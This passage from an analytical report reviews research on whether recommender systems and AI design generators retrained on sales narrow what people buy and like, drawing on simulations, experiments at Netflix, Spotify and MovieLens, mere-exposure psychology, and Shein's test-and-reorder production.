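A firm could run a cheaper test on its own by keeping an untouched copy of its original generator. Each season it would give the same prompts to that copy and to the generator retrained on sales data, then compare how varied the designs are. The prompts should include some from the first season, because merchants who have learned what sells may write narrower prompts, which would make both generators appear to narrow.

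This comparison would still miss any narrowing from the developer's own preference tuning. If that tuning raised stripes from 50% to 73% of the output, and the firm's tuning on sales then raised them to 88%, comparing against the untouched copy would reveal only the second increase. To measure the first, the firm would need the developer's version from before any preference tuning.

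## Do recommendation systems make people's choices more alike?

Even if a generator's designs are varied, customers mostly see the ones that a recommender ranks near the top. If many people see the same few designs, their purchases can become more alike without any change in the designs or in anyone's taste. Experiments on real customers have found that recommenders made purchases more alike in some cases and less alike in others.

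### A recommender that learns from its own effects

When someone buys a shirt that a recommender showed them, the sale may reflect their taste, the recommendation or both. The two are hard to separate because the recommender chose the shirt based on the buyer's earlier purchases. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated recommenders that treat every choice as evidence of taste, whether or not a recommendation influenced it.

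The simulated market has 100 users, and ten new items arrive in each round. Every item has a fixed value to each user, and users know roughly 98% of that value. In each round, every user takes one item they haven't had before, choosing the one for which the known value multiplied by n^(−0.8) is highest, where n is the item's place in their recommendations. To be chosen over the item in first place, an item in second place has to be worth 1.7 times as much, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times as much.

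Chaney and colleagues compared four common recommendation methods. One ranks items by popularity. Content filtering matches an item's attributes to the user's past choices, and social filtering uses the choices of the user's friends. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers learned from past choices. They also used two benchmarks, a random recommender and an "ideal" one that is given the value of every item to every user.

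To measure how alike choices became, they paired each user with the most similar other user, according to the system. They calculated how much each pair's choices overlapped, as in the example of the four shirt buyers. They then subtracted the overlap under the ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same things.

When the systems trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained every round, overlap rose above the ideal level under all four methods and kept rising. Randomly paired users also became more alike, most under the popularity ranking and least under content filtering.

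This extra overlap didn't bring people better items. Users whose choices overlapped most with their partner's generally fell furthest short of the ideal. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose most, because a short list of numbers describes them poorly.

The same problem distorts comparisons between recommenders. Researchers often hide part of a platform's records and check which system best predicts the hidden choices. But the platform's own recommender influenced those choices, so the test favours systems that resemble it. One remedy is to give more weight to choices of items that users were unlikely to see. In a preliminary trial with repeated training, such weighting made the recommendations more useful and people's choices less alike.

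### Which assumptions matter?

Users in this simulation know almost exactly what they want, yet they give up a lot of value to choose from the top of the list. A recommender can do less to make people's choices alike when they pay less attention to rank. Chaney and colleagues report that the results held for other rank formulas, but their simulated users must choose an item in every round, whereas a shopper who sees nothing appealing can leave.

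The comparison between one round of training and repeated training also doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because a system that trains once both stops learning from its own effects and can't recommend anything added later. Its influence may fade for both reasons. The loss of usefulness is measured against a recommender that knows everyone's tastes perfectly, so it doesn't imply that people would be better off without recommendations.

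Finally, tastes never change in the simulation, even as people's choices become more alike. The result therefore supports the claim that recommenders narrow what people buy, without showing any effect on what they like. *T-RECS* (2021), a shared simulation tool, includes a reconstruction of the model that makes it easier for other researchers to vary such assumptions.

### A simulation based on real viewers

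Other models of choice give different results. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, for instance, consumption was generally spread more evenly when users relied more on recommendations. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) provides a more realistic test, fitting a model of choice to 35 days of viewing by about two million US Netflix subscribers, who had roughly 7,000 titles to choose from.

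The model scores each title for each viewer based on their viewing history, and adds a bonus if the title appears prominently on their home page. The model also lets viewers choose to watch nothing. Netflix adds some randomness to its recommendations to learn from it, and the researchers used this randomness to separate the effect of a recommendation from the viewer's own interest.

They checked the model against a five-week experiment in which eight groups of about a million people each saw more of certain kinds of title. The model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. They then simulated replacing Netflix's current recommender with three simpler ones.

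| Replacement | Chance of watching anything that day | HHI of viewing | Gini of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The HHI, or Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing. For the two shirts with 80% and 20% of sales, it is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, compared with 0.5 if they sold equally. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives an effective number of titles, which would fall by 27% with matrix factorisation and by 30% with the popularity list. The Gini coefficient hardly changes, probably because it gives less weight to the biggest hits.

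Matrix factorisation concentrates choices here, as it did in Chaney and colleagues' simulation. But Netflix's current system leaves viewing almost as spread out as random recommendations would, while getting people to watch much more. Personalisation can therefore avoid most of the concentration if the system predicts well enough what each person wants.

This doesn't refute the earlier result about retraining. The Netflix simulation swaps one set of recommendations for another without retraining any system on the viewing that follows, so it can't show an effect that builds up over many rounds. It also uses a basic, untuned version of matrix factorisation.

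### Why shoppers can discover more and still buy the same things

Fleder and Hosanagar showed how a recommender could broaden each person's purchases while concentrating sales overall. Their explanation concerns collaborative filters, which recommend what similar customers bought. Such a system can't recommend a product with little sales history, even if people would love it. Popular products are recommended more, so they sell more, which leads to still more recommendations. Customers discover products that are new to them, but these are often the same products that other customers discover.

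Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested this with data from a randomised experiment at a large North American online retailer, covering 82,290 products and 1,138,238 customers. The experiment compared "people who bought this also bought" and "people who viewed this also viewed" recommendations with no recommendations.

Sales became more concentrated, as measured by the Gini coefficient, across a wide range of product categories. Recommendation lists based on purchases had a larger effect than lists based on views. Individual customers' purchases did not necessarily become less varied, and sometimes became more varied. Lee and Hosanagar analysed which products people bought together and found that customers explored new kinds of product, but that similar customers explored the same ones.

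Niche products sold more than before but lost market share. If a bestseller goes from 100 sales to 150 and a niche product from 10 to 12, the niche product's maker is better off, but the product's share falls from 9% to 7%. A firm that designs its next range according to market share would make fewer products of that kind, even though demand for them had grown.

This is the field experiment most relevant to clothes, because customers were spending money on physical products. However, it tested simple collaborative filters, and a retailer with a more advanced system might get a different result.

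### Music and podcasts on Spotify

Two large studies have examined how varied each person's listening is on the streaming service Spotify. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million paying listeners in July 2019. They represented each song as 40 numbers (an embedding), learned from which songs appear together in more than 850 million playlists.

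A listener's score is the average cosine similarity between each song they played and the average of those songs. Someone who plays nearly identical songs scores close to 1. Someone who splits their time equally between two unrelated songs, with a similarity of 0, scores about 0.71.

For the vast majority of listeners, the music Spotify selected was less varied than the music they chose themselves. Listeners whose music had become more varied since July 2018 also tended to have shifted towards choosing their own. But Anderson and colleagues point out that people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and find their own music when they want a change. In that case, the recommender would be meeting a demand for similar music, not creating it. The "algorithmic" category also includes editors' playlists, so the comparison isn't purely between people and software.

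Among equally active Spotify listeners, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave and, if they used the free version, up to 35 points more likely to start paying. If variety makes people stay and pay, a recommender that narrows their listening costs the company money in the long run. But it could equally be that keen music lovers both explore more and stay longer.

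In the short run, personalised recommendations work better for people with narrow tastes. Anderson and colleagues ran a one-week randomised test on 540,000 free users, who listened to playlists of hits from different decades. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's past listening instead of by popularity raised plays by 26% among people with narrow tastes and by 10% among people with broad ones. The test didn't measure whether anyone's listening became narrower.

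Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, measured this in a two-week experiment with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each user saw a row of ten recommended podcasts. For a random part of the sample, a neural network selected the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

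Users with personalised recommendations played 28.9% more podcasts on average, and almost all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have played none. Among those who played at least one, each person's listening was less varied, with 11.5% lower entropy across 13 categories such as comedy and true crime. But users differed more from one another in what they played. A measure of how far each person's mix of categories differs from the average mix rose from 0.710 to 0.753. Plays were also spread more evenly among the top 1,000 podcasts, with the Gini coefficient falling from 0.692 to 0.642.

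In this case, each person's choices narrowed and people became less alike, which is the opposite of what happened at the retailer. A similar system for clothes might show one customer only florals and another only stripes, and both styles would keep selling.

The comparison of individual variety isn't fully randomised, because the recommendations also changed who listened at all. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast under either system, and found that their listening also became less varied. Listening also narrowed by 3.3% in parts of the app where everyone got the same recommendations. This may be because the recommendations being tested influenced what people went looking for.

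The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, which is evidence against a lasting change in habits after two weeks of exposure. However, Spotify gave everyone the personalised version in late May, within a month of the end, and this would also have made the groups more alike.

### Do people follow a recommendation because they see it or because they trust it?

Recommendations could influence choices by making an item visible or by telling people they will probably like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each of 1,006 users, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them at random into three matched groups of 250.

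Over about six months, the site recommended films from only one group. It showed users the titles and posters of films from that group and a second, and asked how much they expected to like each one. It neither recommended nor asked about films in the third group, and users watched 1.2% of these. Asking about a film raised that figure by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the figure by 1.8 points.

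Recommendations changed people's expectations most when they were unsure about a film. They became more certain, and their expected rating moved closer to the site's prediction. They were also much more likely to open the film's details page. So people were partly treating recommendations as information. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, simulated users already know nearly everything about an item and simply favour the top of the list. If people follow recommendations because they learn something useful, more similar choices may leave them better off.

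The experiment probably understates the effect of exposure, in this report's sense, because films in the survey appeared only briefly, while recommended films appeared prominently on the home page. Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that showing a title to an average Netflix viewer roughly tripled the chance that they would watch it. But this effect accounted for only 7% of the gap in viewing between people who were recommended a title and average viewers who weren't. About 51% came from choosing people who were already more likely to watch the title, and 42% from choosing people who responded more strongly to the recommendation.

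In the MovieLens experiment, Aridor and colleagues found a way that choices could narrow without a change in taste, though they didn't measure variety. Watching a film makes people more certain about similar films, and people are more likely to watch films they feel certain about. Likewise, a customer who buys one linen shirt may buy another because they know what to expect from it. Their sales record would then look as if they had come to like linen more.

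### Newer recommenders move viewing away from the biggest hits

The largest recent experiment suggests that improving recommenders now makes consumption less concentrated. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups among 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender Netflix had at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it.

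With the improved system, the HHI of recommendations fell by 5.7% and the HHI of plays by 1.2%. Viewing shifted from the most popular 5% of titles towards others in the more popular half of the catalogue. The less popular half barely gained. People watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles. They also finished more titles, though the average title they started was about as good a match as before.

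The proposed explanation is that a recommender shows hits when it can't confidently predict what someone wants. Suppose 30% of viewers would most enjoy a moderately popular series, and the system identifies half of them and shows the rest a hit. If it improves to identifying 60%, another 3% of all viewers get the series instead of the hit. If only 2% of viewers would most enjoy a niche film, raising the share identified from 10% to 20% changes the recommendation for just 0.2% of all viewers. Better predictions therefore increase recommendations of moderately popular titles the most.

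This supersedes the older view that personalisation must strengthen bestsellers, at least for companies with Netflix's data and expertise. Netflix used matrix factorisation, which concentrated choices in both simulations, about ten years earlier. A small clothes shop with a basic "also bought" list may still resemble the retailer in Lee and Hosanagar's experiment.

All of the researchers worked for Netflix during the project, though no change to the recommender was designed to promote moderately popular titles. The effects are small because the experiment tested only two months of improvements. It didn't compare Netflix with and without recommendations, and it measured how concentrated viewing was but not how much any two people's viewing overlapped.

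### Why the findings conflict

| Study | Recommender | Compared with | Variety within one person's choices | Variety across everyone's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar | "Also bought" and "also viewed" lists | No recommendations | Steady or higher | Lower |
| Anderson and colleagues | Spotify's playlists and radio | Music people chose themselves | Lower (a correlation) | Not measured |
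| Holtz and colleagues | Podcasts chosen from music history | Popular podcasts in the user's demographic group | Lower | Higher |
| Zielnicki and colleagues | Netflix's current system | Popularity list or matrix factorisation (simulated) | Not measured | Higher |
| Aridor and colleagues (Netflix experiment) | Netflix's improved system | The same system without the improvements | Slightly more titles | Higher |

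Much of the disagreement about overall variety comes from studies using different baselines. Suppose the Gini coefficient of a shop's sales is 0.6 without recommendations, 0.7 with personalised ones and 0.8 with a bestseller list. The personalised system then concentrates sales compared with no recommendations, but spreads them out compared with the list. The retail experiment made the first kind of comparison and the podcast experiment made the second, so their results could both be true of the same recommender.

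The effect also depends on the algorithm. Lee and Hosanagar's review of earlier work lists several studies in which systems that match products by their attributes increased variety, while collaborative filters reduced it. Systems that match by attributes can recommend a product before it has sold. The podcast recommender had a similar advantage because it predicted people's interests from their music, not from what other participants were playing.

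Different measures can reverse the result even within one experiment. Holtz and colleagues found that podcast recommendations reduced individual variety, measured by entropy, by 11.5% among people who played podcasts. Averaged over everyone in the experiment, variety rose by 21%, because the recommendations led more people to start playing podcasts, and people who play nothing have an entropy of zero.

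They suggest that their results differ from the retailer's partly because they measured variety across categories instead of individual products. That can't fully explain the difference in overall variety, since the Gini coefficient for individual podcasts also showed plays spreading out. The differences in baseline and algorithm seem a more likely explanation.

*Follow the guides* (2021), a study of online music listening, reports that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can push variety in opposite directions, depending strongly on the type of user. French radio stations in the same period repeated songs more than listeners did on their own, but often played more songs by less popular artists. Moving from radio to a recommender could therefore increase one kind of variety and reduce another.

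The hardest difference to resolve between these studies is their timescale. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, choices become more alike as the recommender keeps retraining, but the podcast recommendations stayed fixed for the whole two weeks. The Netflix experiment lasted longer, but a test of this kind includes only a small fraction of subscribers, so the system presumably learned mostly from people outside it. If years of retraining had already changed what everyone watches, the effect would be present in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal it. To detect it, a company would have to run separate recommenders in separate markets for a long time, each learning only from its own customers.

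### What changes when the system also makes the designs?

Training on choices the system itself influenced is as much a problem for a generator as for a recommender, because a reward model fitted to clicks picks up their position bias.

The Netflix results are harder to apply to generative design. A recommender can send people to moderately popular titles only because someone has already made them. It can also reverse its effects, because a film it stops recommending stays in the catalogue, where people can search for it. If a generator stops making a style, there is nothing in that style for the recommender to show or for customers to find.

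Even in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, the ten new items in each round have the same range of attributes regardless of users' earlier choices. In the terms used for generators, these items are a constant supply of reference data. If they resembled recently popular items, choices would probably become even more alike, because users would have fewer alternatives. Chaney and colleagues anticipated this when they noted that companies such as Amazon and Netflix were producing content based on their customers' behaviour.

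New designs also have no sales history, so a recommender that relies on sales history will tend to overlook them. Firms can reduce this problem by predicting demand from a design's features. Zielnicki and colleagues built a second version of their model that does this for titles not yet on Netflix, using descriptions and human labels. It explained 65% of the variation in the results of their experiment, compared with 73% for the main version. A clothing firm could use such a model to score designs before making them, but the model would have learned from past choices, so it would have little basis for judging a style unlike anything the firm had sold.

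Better recommenders could also encourage firms to make more varied designs. If a firm can find the 5% of customers who want an unusual coat, making that coat becomes worthwhile, especially if a generator lowers the cost of designing it. Aridor and colleagues similarly conclude from the Netflix experiment that moderately popular titles become a better investment as recommenders improve. Holtz and colleagues add that producers may do better with many cheap niche items if people's choices differ more.

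That incentive is stronger in streaming than in fashion. A subscriber can try an unfamiliar series at no extra cost, while a shopper has to pay for an unfamiliar coat and return it if it doesn't suit them. The firm also has to make the coat, unless it takes orders first. A generator can therefore add or reduce variety, depending partly on whether the firm uses sales to learn what each group of customers wants or to find the one design that sells best across all groups.

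## Does exposure change what people like, or only what they choose?

Recommendations change what people buy and watch, but a design can sell better for several reasons that leave taste as it was. Suppose a shop moves its floral dresses to the top of its home page and weekly sales rise from 100 to 150. There are at least five possible explanations for the extra 50:

- More shoppers saw the dresses, and some of them already liked florals (availability).
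- Shoppers learned something from the display, for example that the shop expected the dresses to suit them (information).
- Shoppers saw that other people were buying the dresses and did the same (imitation).
- Some shoppers bought one floral dress and then kept buying florals without comparing them with anything else (habit).
- Shoppers came to find florals more attractive than before (liking).

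Taste has changed only if what people like has changed, but the sales figure is 150 in every case, so it can't show whether that happened. Economists call this an identification problem because several causes fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind can't show which one is right. Models in which preferences drift towards whatever people see simply assume that liking changes.

Liking can also cause exposure. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), the psychologist Robert Zajonc compared how much high-school students liked seven vegetables with the number of tons farmers grew of each. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Zajonc pointed out that this alone proves little, since people may like roses because so many grow, or growers may plant many roses because people like them. *BRAND*, a database of people's ratings of brands, has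 the same ambiguity. More familiar brands were better liked, with a correlation of 0.73, but people become familiar with a brand partly by buying it because they like it.

### Eight charts from the same 48 songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes how Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a music website, Music Lab, to isolate imitation. The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands, which the 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download. A randomly chosen group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

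The researchers divided the people who saw download counts among eight "worlds". Each world started with no downloads, and its visitors saw only that world's counts. Because the songs were the same and the audiences were alike, only chance and the influence of earlier visitors could make a song rank high in one world and low in another.

In one experiment the songs appeared in a grid, in random order. In another they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top for people who saw counts. The table gives the Gini coefficient of downloads and the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. For people who saw no counts, the researchers measured this difference between random halves of the group.

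| Layout | Gini without counts | Gini with counts | Difference in share without counts (percentage points) | Difference in share with counts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random order | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Column, ranked by downloads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

With 48 songs, the average market share is 2.1%, so a difference of 1.3 points is large. Songs that did well without counts rarely failed and songs that did badly rarely became hits, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The column results combine the influence of count and position, because a popular song had both a high count and a better position. In the grid, where only the count could matter, the effect was much smaller.

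A download is still a choice, so these charts don't reveal whether anyone's liking changed. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data by splitting each download into two steps:

P(download) = P(listen) × P(download after listening)

They concluded that the counts of other people's choices influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they wanted a song once they had heard it.

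In their model, the chance that a visitor tries a song is proportional to its position score multiplied by (αA + D), where A is the appeal of the song's title, D is its number of downloads so far, and α is a constant. α acts like a stock of imaginary downloads, divided among the songs according to the appeal of their titles before anyone arrives. The best-fitting value was 900 for the grid and 200 for the column. Position aside, after 1,000 real downloads, those downloads make up 53% of the weight in the grid and 83% in the column. The model keeps the chance of downloading a song after hearing it constant throughout.

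This model's Gini was 0.52, close to the column's real 0.51. When Krumme and colleagues extended the simulation to 100,000 listens, the Gini rose to 0.69 and the worlds still had different hits. So charts can diverge for a very long time even if what people like doesn't change.

The evidence for the two-step account is less direct than it sounds. Krumme and colleagues found that the appeal of a song's title hardly predicted whether listeners downloaded it, but the data they plot for this come from people who saw no download counts. The model's good fit also supports the account, though they chose α to match the results. Each person took part only once, so the experiment could not detect changes in taste over months.

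In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) let charts form and then inverted them, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall. This drop suggests that the charts sent people to songs they liked less, and that many noticed once they listened.

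Online clothes shoppers judge a garment only after paying for it, so a firm that records orders but not returns would miss most of the kind of correction that occurred in Music Lab.

### Liking things after seeing them often

Psychologists have better evidence that exposure can change liking itself. Zajonc called this the mere exposure effect and tested it by showing people unfamiliar things 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, for about two seconds each time. The experiment with invented "Turkish" words had 72 participants. Each of the 12 words appeared at every frequency across participants, so the result could not be explained by some words sounding more pleasant than others. Further experiments used Chinese-like characters and yearbook photographs of men. Ratings ran from 0 to 6.

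| Material | Rating with no exposure | Rating after 25 exposures | Items that people rated higher when they saw them more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

Participants guessed whether each word or character meant something good or bad. They said how much they might like what they saw only when shown the photographs, and the gain was smallest there.

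Liking rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 to 10 exposures adds about as much as going from 10 to 100. Zajonc used this to explain why another team had found no effect when it repeated ordinary English words, which people had already encountered thousands of times. Likewise, ten more views should increase liking very little for a plain striped shirt, but more for an unfamiliar cut.

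The effect also depends on what people are exposed to. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but had no effect on unpleasant or very pleasant ones. If the same is true of clothes, a shop could win people over to a style they are indifferent to, but not to one they dislike. According to *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, the effect is somewhat weaker for paintings and drawings than for other images. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found no effect for painted portraits, though with only 24 participants. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes another study that found no effect, this time with faces. The researchers suspected that people were reluctant to say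 they disliked someone because of their face.

The timing of repetitions also affects liking. In *When twice is better than once*, liking rose when other items came between the repetitions but not when the same item appeared twice in a row. Shopping feeds and advertising campaigns usually space their repetitions this way.

Psychologists disagree about why repeated exposure increases liking. Zajonc suggested that new things provoke a mild fear, which fades when nothing bad happens. Skin conductance, a measure of arousal, fell as people saw the same word again, which supports his explanation. Others argue that repetition makes an item easier to process and that people mistake this ease for liking. A third explanation is that frequent items stand out from the items around them. In that case, a design's share of what people see would matter more than its total number of views, and a shop that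 showed every design twice as often would not change how much people liked them.

### Boredom, curiosity and the wish to differ

Psychologists pooled 268 curves of liking against exposure from 81 articles and found that liking typically rose and then fell as exposure increased. *Headlines win elections*, a study of political news, reports that in earlier work liking reliably increased at about 10 presentations, but that the effect reversed for some material, especially at 30 or more.

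*Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure* (Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, 2004) tested whether the effect of exposure depends on attention. Forty students heard 15-second excerpts of orchestral music 2, 8 or 32 times. Half had to identify the lead instrument, so they listened closely. The other half heard the music quietly in one ear while following a story in the other. Everyone then rated these excerpts and some new ones from 1 to 7.

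Among the close listeners, average liking ranged from 3.50 to 4.65 and peaked after eight plays. By 32 plays, boredom had erased the gain, and they liked the excerpts no more than new ones. Among people who heard the music in the background, liking was still rising at 32 plays.

A shopper who scrolls past hundreds of dresses is probably more like the background listener. Exposure that people barely notice could therefore shift liking for longer than exposure that holds their attention. In the earlier example of a common design and a preferred one, boredom prevents lock-in only if it is at least as strong as the pull of exposure. The close listeners' boredom reached that level, but the experiment measured boredom with individual excerpts, not with a style. A clothes shop can change the colour or sleeve of a garment before people tire of it.

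People also seek out new things, and a firm can misread this as liking. Zajonc describes experiments by a colleague, Harrison, who measured how much one group explored words, characters and photographs and how much another group liked them. The correlations were between −0.60 and −0.69, so the items one group explored most tended to be the ones the other group liked least. Zajonc thinks people look longer at something unfamiliar to find out whether it is a threat. Clicks on an unusual dress may likewise reflect curiosity. A system trained on clicks could then favour odd designs that few people would wear. This would work against narrowing, but the clicks wouldn't be good evidence of taste.

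The wish to be different can change what people buy without changing what they find attractive. The economist Harvey Leibenstein named this the snob effect in 1950. Suppose everyone in a town scores dress A at 7 for looks and dress B at 5, but subtracts 1 point for every 10% of people who wear the same dress. If 60% wear A and 40% wear B, A's net score is 7 − 6 = 1 and B's is 5 − 4 = 1. Nobody then gains by switching, so sales settle at 60% to 40%, although everyone still thinks A looks better.

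In this example, sales are more varied than tastes. A firm that treated sales as a measure of what people like would conclude that two-fifths of its customers prefer the look of B. The effect is likely to be stronger for clothes than for films people watch at home, because other people see what someone is wearing.

### Do displayed ratings change enjoyment or only the score?

Recommenders often show a predicted rating, such as four stars out of five, alongside the product. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether this number changes people's own ratings. In two of their three laboratory experiments, participants rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and their ratings still moved towards the one the system had shown them.

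This is an example of anchoring, in which a number people have seen pulls their own estimate towards it. The shift was proportional to how far the researchers had raised or lowered the displayed rating. It also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, so they were treating the number partly as information.

It is less clear that they enjoyed the programme more. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a follow-up by the same researchers, compared numerical ratings with graphical ones. The graphical displays reduced the bias, but none removed it. The researchers found that part of the bias, but not all of it, arose because people answered on the same kind of scale as the recommendation. That part is a change in how people report their liking.

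If anchoring affects only the reported score, retraining can correct a mistake over time. Suppose viewers would give a programme 3 stars on their own, but the system displays 4 and they move 40% of the way towards it, reporting 3.4. If the system displays 3.4 next, new viewers report 3.16, and the following group reports about 3.06. The error shrinks because each group's own opinion is still 3. If the display instead made people enjoy the programme more, there would be no fixed opinion to return to, and 3.4 might be an accurate record of how much they liked it.

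### Brand choices that survive a move

Laboratory experiments last minutes or hours. The best evidence over much longer periods comes from people who move to a different city. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow, 2012) combined the life histories of American consumers with records of their purchases of packaged goods. People who moved to a city find the same brands at the same prices as people who have always lived there, so if the two groups consistently buy different brands, current availability can't be the reason.

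When people moved to a new city, their buying patterns shifted about 60% of the way towards those of the new city almost at once, and the rest of the way slowly. For example, if 60% of shoppers in the old city buy brand A and 20% do in the new one, the share of newcomers buying it would fall from 60% to about 36% almost at once, then drift towards 20% over decades. Experiences from 50 years earlier still measurably affected what people bought. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that such lasting preferences account for 40% of the variation in brands' market shares between places.

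The immediate drop shows how far purchases can move before taste has had time to change. Much of what looks like a local taste for brand A is a response to local shelves, prices and advertising. The slow part of the change shows that past experience has lasting effects, and is the strongest reason to take long-term steering by sellers seriously.

However, economists use "preference" for anything about a person that affects their choices when prices and availability are the same, including habit and trust in a familiar name as well as liking the product more. These consumers had also bought and used the brands for years, which is a much stronger experience than seeing pictures of them. People may also keep buying the same coffee for decades because they rarely think about it, whereas fashion gives them a reason to reconsider every season.

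### How to test whether taste has changed

An experiment can separate liking from choice by varying exposure at random and later asking people to rate new items. A clothes shop could randomly assign customers to a feed of 80% striped and 20% floral garments, or to the reverse. After two months, both groups would go back to the same balanced feed. Some weeks later, everyone would rate the same set of unseen garments, shown in random order, with photographs of equal size and no prices, sales counts or star ratings.

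The result is how much more the stripes group favours stripes over florals than the florals group does. Suppose the stripes group gives the new striped garments an average of 4.6 out of 7 and the floral ones 4.4, while the florals group gives both 4.5. The first group favours stripes by 0.2 points and the second by 0, so the feed moved taste towards stripes by 0.2 points. Subtracting this way also cancels any tendency of one group to give higher ratings in general.

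The shop should also ask people to rate some of the garments that appeared in the feeds. Those ratings, together with the sales records, help distinguish the possible causes.

| What the feed changed | Sales during the feed | Later ratings of garments in the feed | Later ratings of new garments in that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Higher | No change | No change |
| Imitation | Higher if people see sales counts | No change without the counts | No change |
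| Habit | Higher, and stays higher afterwards | No change | No change |
| Information about particular garments | Higher | May change | No change |
| Liking for particular garments | Higher | Higher | No change |
| Liking for the style | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The experiments by Zajonc and by Szpunar and colleagues varied exposure at random and collected ratings under nearly equal conditions, but the gains they measured were for words, pictures and excerpts that people had already encountered. The last column matters most for a feedback loop in design, because next season's garments will be new. Szpunar and colleagues mention research by Zajonc and others in which exposure also raised liking for things people had not seen, but that research used images flashed too briefly for people to notice, so it may not apply to an ordinary shop.

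Some ambiguity would remain, because a customer who buys a linen shirt and finds it comfortable may rate all linen more highly. To separate learning about a product from coming to like its look, the shop could stop some customers from buying during the experiment, or have everyone try on the new garments before rating them.

The smaller the shift in taste, the more people an experiment needs to detect it. If customers' preference for stripes over florals has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point shift requires about 35 people per group, while the same chance of detecting a 0.1-point shift requires about 3,500. A null result from a laboratory experiment with a few dozen people would therefore not rule out a small shift, which could still matter commercially if it affected millions of shoppers and grew each season.

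To measure narrowing, the shop would need a third group shown an equal mix of many styles. It could then compare the groups on how many styles each person rates highly and how much favourites differ from person to person.

Image generators would make such a test easier to run. The shop could produce pairs of pictures with the same cut, model and lighting but different prints, and be certain that nobody had seen them before. It should make all the pictures this way and mention AI to either all of the groups or none of them. Otherwise, the ratings could reflect how people feel about AI as well as how they feel about stripes.

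## What does fast fashion show?

Fast fashion companies run the sales loop with real garments, at a scale no experiment could match. Shein's *Business* is the operations chapter of the document the company filed in July 2026, before listing its shares in Hong Kong. Shein wrote it partly to attract investors, so its praise of the company deserves some caution, but it gives specific figures and explains how sales determine what the factories make.

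### From Zara to Shein

Clothing companies traditionally decide months ahead what to make for a season and how much of it. Under "quick response", a company makes a small amount first, watches how it sells, and then decides the rest of its production. The best-known example is Zara, which steadily sends till data to its designers.

Shein concedes that its test-and-reorder method "is not novel", but says it has applied the method at unprecedented scale. The business began in 2012, according to the *Risk Factors* chapter of the same document. Huxiu's *最低调的80后创业富豪，露面了* (2026), a Chinese business article, adds that the founder, Xu Yangtian, previously sold search-engine marketing to exporters, and that the company started with wedding dresses.

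A Zara store has limited rail space, and everyone who walks in sees the same clothes. Shein's app has room for millions of products and arranges them differently for each customer, so Shein has much more control over which clothes each customer sees.

### How test and reorder works

Shein describes five steps.

1. **First batch.** Shein uses its data to predict which products are likely to sell, and manufacturers make 100 to 200 of each.
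2. **Orders.** Customers choose products on the app or website.
3. **Reading and reordering.** Shein analyses purchases in real time, identifies "winning products" and tells suppliers what it has learned. It places large reorders for the winners, and its software can pick factories with spare capacity.
4. **Restocking.** The factories mass-produce the winners, which can be back in stock in as few as five days.
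5. **Traffic optimisation.** Shein uses data and algorithms to keep showing customers "products they like".

The process is highly automated. Shein reports that a low single-digit percentage of its stock goes unsold, and that it turned over its stock in 36 days on average in 2025. Unlike Alibaba's merchants, Shein pays for a small batch before it has any orders, so a failed style leaves it with at most a couple of hundred unsold garments.

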